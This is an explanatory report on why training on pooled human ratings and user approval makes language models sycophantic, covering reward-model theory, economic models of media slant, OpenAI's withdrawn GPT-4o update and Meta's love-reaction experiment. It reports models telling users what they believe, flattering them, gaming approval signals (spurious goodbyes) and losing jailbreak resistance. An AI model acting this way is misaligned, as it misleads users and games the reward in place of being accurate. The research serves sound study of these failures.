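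In voting theory, the Borda count ranks candidates by how well they do on average against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count when fitted to votes shaped by "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization orders answers the same way.

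In the example, the correcting answer wins an average of 66.6% of its comparisons, the agreeing answer 63.6% and the hedging answer 19.9%, so the reward model ranks them in that order. This matches neither group's ranking, because the experts would have put hedging second and the casual raters would have put agreeing first. The reward model also ranks the correcting answer above the agreeing one, even though the agreeing answer narrowly wins a direct vote between the two. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward models restricted to simple weighted sums of an answer's features can also contradict majorities in this way, even when raters compare all pairs equally often.

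Including the hedge, which casual raters dislike, helps the correction. Casual raters prefer agreement to the correction, but they choose both over the hedge at similar rates (93% for agreement and 88% for the correction), so their preference has little effect in these comparisons. The experts' preference for the correction has its full effect, because they choose agreement over the hedge 25% of the time and the correction over the hedge 75% of the time.

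The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer shows to raters. If raters see the agreeing and correcting answers together more than about 3.4 times as often as they see either one with the hedge, the direct vote between them dominates and the agreeing answer ranks first, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change this. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups, raising the proportion of one answer in the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The two leading answers in that example are almost tied, as they are here. If one answer were far ahead, the mix of pairs would have to change much more to affect the order.

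Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in real opinions, using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party, then combined the groups. The Borda count put the third of the four options first, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average score. A moderate change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. They chose this question to illustrate the problem, so the result shows that such reversals can happen with real data, but not how common they are.

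### What the pool gives up

A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers vote on whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are well off and would rather read something else, they outvote the rest 80 to 20. Leaving out the grant is slightly more convenient for them, but the other 20% may not learn how to pay for college.

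Several papers describe the result as the larger group's preferences prevailing. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, write that a single reward model favours dominant groups, and *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) offers a proof that one reward model cannot serve sufficiently different groups. But group size isn't the only factor. In the example of the cold, the experts' preference prevails even though they make up only 30% of the pool, because the casual raters who make up the other 70% are divided. The low-income students are outvoted because the majority is united.

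Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. Occasional misclicks by casual raters would fit that condition, but a preference for agreement would not, because it systematically favours one kind of answer.

Gölz and colleagues study how much pooling could reduce people's satisfaction in the worst case. They define an alignment method's distortion as the highest average value any allowed model could give people, divided by the average value the trained model gives them. If raters pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, each rater supplies one vote, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. The distortion of ordinary RLHF without a penalty can be higher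 than that, but it stays below about 6.4.

Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes RLHF's worst case much worse, and the distortion can then grow exponentially as raters become more decisive. In the example behind this result, nearly all the votes involve a popular answer that the model can hardly ever produce. The fit is accurate for that answer but poor for the two answers the model has to choose between, so training can favour the wrong one. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the problem would be as severe if raters compared answers the model normally gives. A developer can reduce this mismatch by collecting votes on the current model's answers.

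Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on actual reward models, though the two sets of votes differed in the raters' instructions, not their expertise. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in half the votes and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers fitted one reward model to each half and one to both, and tested all three on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so 3.7% of the time. The combined model did so 25.1% of the time, so pooling lost much of the resistance to jailbreaks that the harmlessness votes produced on their own. The combined model matched people's judgements of helpfulness 68.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%.

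### When does training increase agreement?

The calculations about the cold assumed a single agreeing answer with a single score. A model can agree in thousands of ways, some of which raters will like more than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, work out what happens in general. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and label each possible answer $A = 1$ if it endorses the belief and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the exact change in how often the model agrees:

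$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

$r$ is an answer's score and $\beta$ is the optimization strength. The covariance and the average $\mathrm{E}$ are taken over the answers the starting model would give. Training weights each answer in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, and the covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting answers. In the example with a 10% expert share, the weights are 6.84 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting answers. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 5.84, or 1.23, and the average weight is 2.75. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives an increase of 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%, as in the table.

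This factor, here 0.3 × 0.7, is large when the starting model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer. With the same votes and optimization strength, a model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing only about 6% of the time. What the model has learned before RLHF therefore limits the damage a biased pool of raters can do.

For light optimization, the theorem reduces to the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, a small amount of training raises agreement.

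Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the votes using what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For every pairing of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one into the score gap it implies, then average the results. When the votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. In the two-answer example, it is 0.38 at a 10% expert share and zero at 27%.

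Because the statistic averages implied scores, not votes, a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose all the raters are casual. 90% of the model's agreeing answers are ordinary, and raters prefer them to the correction 65% of the time. The other 10% tell the user to take a relative's leftover antibiotics, and raters choose those over the correction once in 500 votes. Agreeing answers still win 58.5% of the votes. But each ordinary one scores 0.62 above the correction and each antibiotics one scores 6.2 below it, so on average agreeing answers score 0.06 below the correction.

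This protects the user only under very light training. With $\beta = 5$, the model learns to give the ordinary agreeing answer instead of the advice about leftover pills, and agreement rises from 30% to about 90%. The best-scoring answers matter more as optimization gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues give an opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections reverse a trend towards agreement once training is strong enough.

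Pooled votes usually don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and when they don't, the bias statistic and the mean reward gap can have opposite signs. In a counterexample with four answers, the statistic is +0.32 and the gap is −0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that the statistic still has the right sign when it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If all the true and predicted vote shares lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 is enough. That corresponds to about 55.5% of votes for agreement, so the guarantee doesn't cover near ties.

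All these theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimization. At an expert share of 25%, agreement leads by 51.25% to 48.75%, and it would take about 6,400 votes on that pair to be reasonably sure which option was ahead. Real reward models are trained on few votes for any given pair and generalise from similar pairs, and training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution. The thresholds of 22% and 27% follow from the invented percentages and these assumptions, so they are not targets for a developer.

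### Testing the prediction on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set, in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers asked a language model for 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human votes.

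The three reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on a problematic minority, roughly 30% to 40%, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. Agreeing answers could have scored well for being encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts have no right answer, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models had only about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for the private ones that large companies use in 2026.

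To test whether the tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the optimization without further training the language model. They split the prompts by which kind of answer the reward model had favoured, then drew new answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

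Some connection was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The useful finding is that the tilt, measured on answers written to order, also appeared when the reward model selected from another model's ordinary answers. That second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. These experiments support the link between reward and behaviour, but none of them varied who the raters were, so they don't show how large a share of experts would have removed the tilt.

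### The expert share on each kind of question

The theorems and the expert share in the worked example both apply to one prompt at a time, so an overall expert share for a training set can be misleading. Suppose 60% of the ratings concern medicine, where half come from experts, and 40% concern personal advice. The overall expert share is 30%, which is above both thresholds, even though none of the personal advice ratings come from experts.

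With the voting rates and optimization strength used in the table, training cuts the model's agreement with users' mistakes from 30% to 3% on medical questions and raises it to 90% on personal advice. If users ask the two kinds of question in the same proportions, the overall rate is 38%, higher than before training. Someone who applied the overall share of 30% to every question would have predicted a fall to 24%.

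*MiCRo* (2025), a method for learning several groups' preferences from mixed data, models this dependence by treating each vote as coming from one of several hidden groups whose weights change with the prompt. The same reasoning applies within a subject. Physicians might rate many answers about cancer drugs and hardly any about colds, so the share that matters for the user with green mucus is physicians' share of the ratings on similar questions.

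What a real reward model learns from one kind of question can affect how it scores answers to another. Experts' votes against false reassurance in medicine might teach it to score correction higher in general, which would help with personal advice. Casual raters' votes on personal advice could equally lead it to score agreement higher in medicine. The theorems leave out these effects, so a developer would have to test the trained model separately on each kind of question to find them. Since specialists are expensive, developers have good reason to use them where mistakes are serious and easy to identify, and casual raters probably have the most influence on everyday advice.

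## Why does pleasing an audience lead to telling it what it believes?

The calculations about pooled ratings used an invented figure, that 65% of casual raters choose the answer that agrees with the user, and did not explain why they would. Economists have studied a similar question about newspapers. Two of their models give different reasons for slant, which is the gap between what a source reports and what its information shows, in the direction its audience favours. In the confirmation model, readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. In the reputation model, readers want only the truth, but they judge a source partly by how well its reports fit what they already believe. The number of well-informed raters needed to remove the slant depends on which reason applies.

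### Readers who enjoy confirmation

The confirmation model comes from *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), which points out that an editor can slant a story without printing anything false. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one editor can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" above a picture of a queue for benefits. Another can run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote an optimistic investment strategist.

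They write a reader's satisfaction with a newspaper as

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi (n - b)^2 - P$$

$\bar{u}$ is the basic value of reading the news and $P$ is the price. $b$ is what the reader believes, $d$ is what the paper's data show, and $s$ is the slant the editor adds, so the published news is $n = d + s$. $\chi$ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\phi$ (phi) measures how much they dislike news that departs from their belief. Because both gaps are squared, the reader hardly minds small ones but strongly dislikes large ones.

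A publisher with no rivals can charge readers everything the paper is worth to them, so the most profitable slant is the one they like best. The publisher should keep adding slant until a little more would annoy readers as much as it comforts them. Setting the derivative of $U$ with respect to $s$ to zero gives $\chi s = \phi(b - d - s)$, and therefore

$$s = \frac{\phi}{\chi + \phi}\,(b - d)$$

The most pleasing report closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the data and the reader's belief. Suppose the user with green mucus thinks the infection has an 80% chance of being bacterial, while the evidence supports 10%. If the user dislikes slant and contradiction equally, so that $\chi = \phi$, the most pleasing report closes half of the 70-point gap and gives 45%. If contradiction bothers the user three times as much as slant, the report gives 62.5%. If $\phi = 0$, the user wants only accuracy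 and gets the true 10%.

This happens even when the audience isn't prejudiced. Readers whose beliefs are right on average still dislike surprises, so the publisher plays down any data that would change their minds in either direction.

When all readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but doesn't reduce slant, because two rival newspapers both choose the same slant as a single newspaper would. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper aims for the middle, provided the spread isn't too wide for it to serve everyone. Two rivals slant their news towards −1.5 and 1.5, positions more extreme than any reader's. Each would gain readers by moving closer to the centre, but the newspapers would then be more alike and have to compete harder on price. Someone who reads both can still recover the full story, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out.

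### Readers who want only the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that slant can arise even if nobody enjoys having their beliefs confirmed. In their model, readers need to know which of two things is true. High-quality sources always know the truth and report it. Ordinary sources have evidence that is right only some of the time, and they can report the opposite of what it shows. Readers can't see which kind a source is, so they infer it from its reports. Sources care what readers infer because their future sales depend on it.

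Suppose the user with the cold now thinks there is a 70% chance that the infection is bacterial, and that an ordinary source's evidence is right 80% of the time. From the user's point of view, a high-quality source has a 70% chance of reporting a bacterial infection. An honest ordinary source has only a 62% chance: 0.7 × 0.8 for correctly reporting a bacterial infection, plus 0.3 × 0.2 for mistaking a viral one. The user therefore expects a high-quality source to agree with them slightly more often than an ordinary one.

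If the user initially thinks the source is equally likely to be high- or low-quality, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is high-quality to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 53%, when the source agrees with the user, and lowers it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 44%, when the source disagrees. The user favors the source that agrees because they reasoned correctly from a mistaken starting belief, not out of vanity.

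An ordinary source whose evidence contradicts the user now has a reason to agree anyway, but it can't do this every time. If ordinary sources always agreed, only high-quality sources would ever contradict the user, and contradiction would prove quality. The incentives balance when an ordinary source agrees exactly as often as the user expects a high-quality one to, which is 70% of the time. Honest reporting produces agreement 62% of the time. The other 8 percentage points must come from the 38% of cases in which the source's evidence contradicts the user, so it misreports in 8/38 of those cases, or about 21%.

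If $\theta$ is the strength of the audience's belief and $\pi$ is the accuracy of an ordinary source's evidence, the general formula is

$$\text{rate of misreporting} = \frac{(2\theta - 1)(1 - \pi)}{\theta(1 - \pi) + (1 - \theta)\pi}$$

This result applies when the audience is at least 50% sure of its belief but the source's evidence is stronger. Misreporting falls to 9% if the user is only 60% sure, and to 12% if the user is 70% sure but the evidence is 90% accurate. Other patterns of reporting can be stable when nobody learns the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on this one because it gives readers the most information, and because the unique solution approaches it as the chance of learning the truth shrinks to zero.

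If readers later learn the truth, they can tell that a source that reported the opposite isn't high-quality. The more likely they are to learn it, the less the source misreports. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that misreporting stops completely once the chance of verification passes a threshold below 100%. Past that point, the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of agreeing with readers, so the source reports honestly even when the truth never comes out.

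Competition can reduce slant in the reputation model because rivals can expose a false report. This works only if the rivals have separate owners, since a single owner with one reputation to protect would have each outlet confirm the others. If readers are divided, outlets may split the market and each slant towards its own side. But an outlet with equal numbers of readers on both sides reports honestly, because slanting towards one side would lose it as much trust on the other side as it gained.

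In the confirmation model, slant is part of what readers pay for. In the reputation model, removing slant could make both readers and publishers better off, but a publisher that can't prove its quality still has a reason to slant its reporting.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching people judge information. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the findings matched their own views. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the experiment as evidence that people resist unwelcome information. Gentzkow and Shapiro reply that a rational person who is unsure how good a study is would do the same.

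### Adding experts to the audience

Neither model has separate groups of expert and casual raters. This report adds them, so the figures below illustrate what might follow and are not results the economists proved.

For the confirmation model, suppose a share $w$ of the raters are experts who care only about accuracy, so that $\phi = 0$ for them, while casual raters also enjoy confirmation. Suppose too that training rewards the average satisfaction of the whole pool. The best slant is then

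$$s = \frac{(1-w)\,\phi}{\chi + (1-w)\,\phi}\,(b - d)$$

With $\chi = \phi = 1$, slant closes 0.50 of the gap when there are no experts, 0.33 when half the raters are experts and 0.09 when 90% are. In the cold example, where the chance of a bacterial infection is 10% given the evidence, the reported chance falls from 45% to 33% and then to 16%. It reaches 10% only when every rater is an expert.

In the reputation model, the probability of verification can stand for the share of raters who learn the truth, for instance by checking a guideline, because the source's average reputation is the same whether every rater learns the truth 20% of the time or 20% of raters always learn it. Suppose again that the user is 70% sure, the evidence is 80% accurate and raters start with even odds that the source is high-quality. Suppose also that the source starts with the same 70% belief as the user and that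 its payoff is proportional to raters' trust.

When an honest source's evidence contradicts the user, switching to agreement would raise its trust among raters who don't check from 44% to 53%, a gain of 8.9 points. Raters who do check give a source 56% trust if its report was right and none if it was wrong. Given its evidence, the source puts the chance that the user is right at 37%, so it expects 20.5% trust from these raters if it agrees and 35.1% if it contradicts the user, a loss of 14.6 points from agreeing. When the gain and loss are weighted by each group's share of raters, honesty earns at least as much trust as agreement once about 38% of raters check.

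| Share of experts, or of raters who learn the truth | Confirmation model: part of the gap that slant closes | Reputation model: how often the source misreports contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 17% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 5% |
| 38% | 0.38 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their shapes are comparable. Slant never quite disappears in the confirmation model because experts' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the slant. A very small slant towards the casual raters' belief therefore pleases those raters and barely bothers the experts. In the reputation model, by contrast, a report is either right or wrong, and a false one loses all the trust of everyone who checks it.

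How the experts' dissatisfaction grows with slant therefore matters a lot. If they marked answers down in proportion to the slant, instead of its square, slant could reach zero with some casual raters still in the pool. With a penalty of 1 per unit of slant and a gap of 1, slant would reach zero once experts made up two-thirds of the pool. Experts may also enjoy confirmation themselves. Mullainathan and Shleifer prove that if two groups enjoy it equally, the best compromise slants towards the weighted average of their beliefs. If the experts already believe what the data show, slant then closes 0.25 of the gap when experts make up 50% of the pool, and 0.05 when they make up 90%.

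The 38% threshold is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the user and the source both start out 60% sure that the infection is bacterial, the threshold drops to 14%, and if both start out 75% sure, it rises to 60%. A source that starts with no leaning has more confidence in its own evidence, so with a user who is 70% sure, only 21% of raters need to check. If experts find the answer to only four questions in five and rely on the same 70% belief for the rest, they would have to make up about 47% of the pool for the source to stay honest. The 27% threshold for pooled votes rested on different assumptions, and none of these numbers is an estimate for a real system.

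Raters do not have to be specialists to learn the truth. A user who tries a suggested bug fix often finds out within minutes whether it works, so the reputation model implies little slant on such questions even if every rater is casual. Advice about treating a cold is harder to check, because a viral infection usually clears up with or without antibiotics. Someone who is wrongly told to take them and then recovers may conclude that the advice was right. Many users also click thumbs up or down before they could know the outcome.

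### Do publishers and paid senders pander?

The best evidence on newspapers comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which compared the language of 433 American dailies with speeches in Congress. The study used 1,000 phrases that one party had said much more often than the other in 2005. For example, Republicans had said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats had said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper whose news pages favoured Republican phrases counted as leaning right. The measure compares newspapers with one another and has no benchmark for accurate reporting.

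Differences in readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant, and 22% among papers in the same state. Differences between owners explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the researchers' benchmark, about 63% of the variation may be measurement error, so readers' politics could account for roughly half of the real variation.

This correlation could also arise if newspapers shaped their readers' politics. To test for that, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted local voting from church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to change much, and the estimated effect of readers on slant stayed about the same. They also estimated the slant that would maximize each paper's profit, and the average paper was close to it. This is good evidence that publishers cater to their readers, but it fits both models, because people who enjoy agreement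 and people who distrust contradiction would buy the same newspapers.

In their earlier paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for signs that verification limits slant. They examined the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. Local fans would presumably have liked to see their teams tipped to win, yet the editors showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams, perhaps because results soon followed. Gentzkow and Shapiro also compared 58 television markets in 2000. Stations divided speaking time more evenly between George W. Bush and Al Gore in markets with more local news broadcasts. Both findings fit the reputation model, but equal time isn't the same as accuracy, and markets with more stations may differ in other ways.

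Thaler (2021) tested the effect of ratings directly in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, an experiment with 750 American social media users, half Democrats or Democratic-leaning and half Republicans. Half the participants were senders and half were receivers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Receivers first said how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer and chose which answer to send for each belief a receiver might have stated. Receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true.

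Some senders could earn more if the receiver rated their message as truthful, while for others the rating did not affect pay. Paying for high truthfulness ratings raised the rate of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, an increase of about a third from a base of 21%. The share of senders who never sent a false message fell from 43% to 21%. The stakes were small, since only ten participants received a bonus, of either $10 or $100.

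Senders responded both to what receivers believed and to what they probably wanted to believe. Senders whose pay depended on ratings sent false messages about 25 points more often when the receiver was certain of the wrong answer than when the receiver was certain of the right one. The reputation model predicts something like this. But at any given level of belief, these senders also sent false messages 7.1 points more often when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true one did. Senders without the incentive showed no party effect. This effect is closer to the confirmation model, although it depends on what people want to be true as well as what they already think.

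Senders might have had a more complicated reason, such as expecting receivers to suspect anyone who criticised their party. Thaler addresses this with another experiment, in which the messages came from a computer. It was run a few months earlier with 500 senders and 50 receivers. Each receiver guessed a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw one message saying the true answer was higher and another saying it was lower. Someone relying only on their stated belief would find the two equally credible. Receivers favoured the message that suited their party 38% of the time and the opposite one 29%.

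The senders in this experiment were in effect betting on which message the receiver would trust. Paying them for a correct bet made them choose the false message about 8 points more often. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) used a similar design to study receivers in more depth and found politically motivated reasoning about immigration, crime, climate change and several other subjects. People therefore seem to trust what suits them more than their prior beliefs alone would justify. But the senders in the main experiment, with 750 people, overestimated this tendency. They expected receivers to rate messages that favoured their party 30 points higher, when the actual gap was about 11 points.

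Another group of senders in the main experiment earned more if receivers judged them more truthful overall than a rival. This incentive had no significant effect on how often they sent false messages. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that judging a source on its whole record may create less pressure to pander than rating each message separately. Preference data usually consist of separate judgements.

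### Where training differs from a market

In the reputation model, readers' suspicion limits the slant. When they expect ordinary sources to pander, agreement impresses them less, which is why misreporting stops at 21%. A reward model, by contrast, keeps giving agreement the same score, however often the language model agrees, until developers retrain it on new votes.

Suppose raters who don't check kept trusting the source as much as they should trust an honest one, at 53% after agreement and 44% after contradiction. If fewer than 38% of raters checked, the source would gain by agreeing every time. Misreporting would jump from none to 100% at that threshold instead of rising gradually to 21%. In actual training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model would soften the jump.

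New votes would reflect suspicion of pandering only if raters noticed that the model had begun to pander. The receivers in Thaler's study did not become more suspicious of senders who had a reason to pander. They knew whether their sender stood to gain from a high rating, and had practised the sender's role themselves, yet they rated messages from senders with that incentive 0.3 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If casual raters are equally trusting, the 21% figure probably understates how far training on their approval could push a model toward pandering.

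Raters who compare two answers also have a simpler task than the readers in the reputation model. Both answers typically come from the same model or closely related ones, so raters don't have to work out how reliable each source is. A user who is 70% sure the infection is bacterial, and who wants to choose the true answer, will pick the one that agrees with them unless the other changes their mind. The other answer may well change it, because a chatbot can explain that viral colds often turn mucus green. The reputation model and Thaler's experiments use messages that give no reasons, so they leave out the main way a good correction could win over a casual rater.

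In the confirmation model, rival newspapers take positions more extreme than the views of their most extreme readers, because being different lets them charge more. Training has no prices, so this result doesn't apply to it. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a single publisher with two newspapers would have no reason to go that far. A company that trains one model on one pool of ratings is more like a publisher with a single newspaper, which aims for the middle. AI companies compete for subscribers, and this could influence which model they release, but it isn't part of the calculation that scores an answer during training.

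A publisher also has to accept the readers it can attract, and those who dislike the paper can stop buying it. A developer, however, can hire more physicians or count each physician's vote several times, so the expert share is partly a design choice. Developers have less control over who supplies thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and retention figures.

Finally, the publishers in both models know what their information shows and deliberately report something else. Training can produce the same pattern in a language model that intends nothing and knows nothing about its raters, but only if the language model sometimes gives such answers to begin with and the reward model scores them accurately enough.

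Slant is harder to identify because it is unintentional. A model may link green mucus to a need for antibiotics because it learned to please users, or because it absorbed a common mistake from the web during pre-training. Only the first is slant, because in the second the answer matches the model's faulty information. Asking the question with and without the user's opinion can help distinguish them, since a model that is only mistaken should give the same wrong answer both times.

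## Does training on user approval make models sycophantic?

The senders in Thaler's experiment pandered for the chance of a small bonus. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval more influence over the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether training on user approval makes models sycophantic, although OpenAI made several other changes in the same update.

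### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

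Adding a new signal can make a model agree with users more often even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose the primary signal scores the agreeing answer about antibiotics half a point below the correction, while users' clicks score it a full point above. With the starting model and optimization strength used earlier (30% agreement and $\beta = 5$), training on the primary signal alone would cut agreement to 3%. If clicks made up 20% of the combined score, the model would agree 14% of the time, and if they made up half, 60%. At 20%, the correction still has the higher combined score, but the model agrees four times as often as it would with the primary signal alone. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives each signal or how it combines them.

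The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It thinks user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, gives the simpler explanation that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the update probably increased the role of user approval instead of introducing it. Isolating the new signal's effect would require retraining the model without it and changing nothing else, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

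Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. It was therefore very unlikely to show where that approval was misleading. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy.

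OpenAI's expert testers came closer to finding the problem. They are experienced designers of model behaviour who know the company's written principles and spend a lot of time with each new version. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

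Casual users' approval therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. Experts also weighed in on the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' judgment. A company can mix its raters carefully during training and still undo that work when it chooses which model to release.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

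OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That might help when people eventually discover a mistake, but not in cases like needless antibiotics, where they may never discover it. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it still used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

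### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a better-controlled comparison at Meta. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only how much users' approval counted, then gave each version to real users.

Han and colleagues measured approval by the heart emoji, or love reaction, that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts were more strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled as loved or not loved. Since most people rarely react to anything, "not loved" usually means only that the user didn't react.

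Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. They were trained on votes from what Han and colleagues call expert annotators, who follow written guidelines but need not be specialists in the subject. The experiment therefore comes close to directly varying the mix of careful and casual raters.

| Version | Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
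|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. A 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

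The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their replies hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. More oddly, the aggressive version learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, including several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

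Safety scores also fell in both versions. Han and colleagues found that love and safety tended to conflict, partly because users seldom give hearts to a refusal, even an appropriate one. But love and helpfulness tended to rise together, so helpfulness may have fallen less because users wanted unhelpful answers than because training put more emphasis on pleasing users and less on everything else. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for how its primary signal lost influence.

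The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that a small weight on users' approval can visibly change a model's manner, and that a larger weight changes it more. It doesn't show whether the models endorsed more false beliefs, because the researchers did not measure sycophancy. They did find that the love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. On the green mucus question, such a model would do little to push training towards the correction, though it would not necessarily push it towards agreement either.

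### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

The idea that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences owes most to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using the tests that became SycophancyEval. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked at what such feedback rewards.

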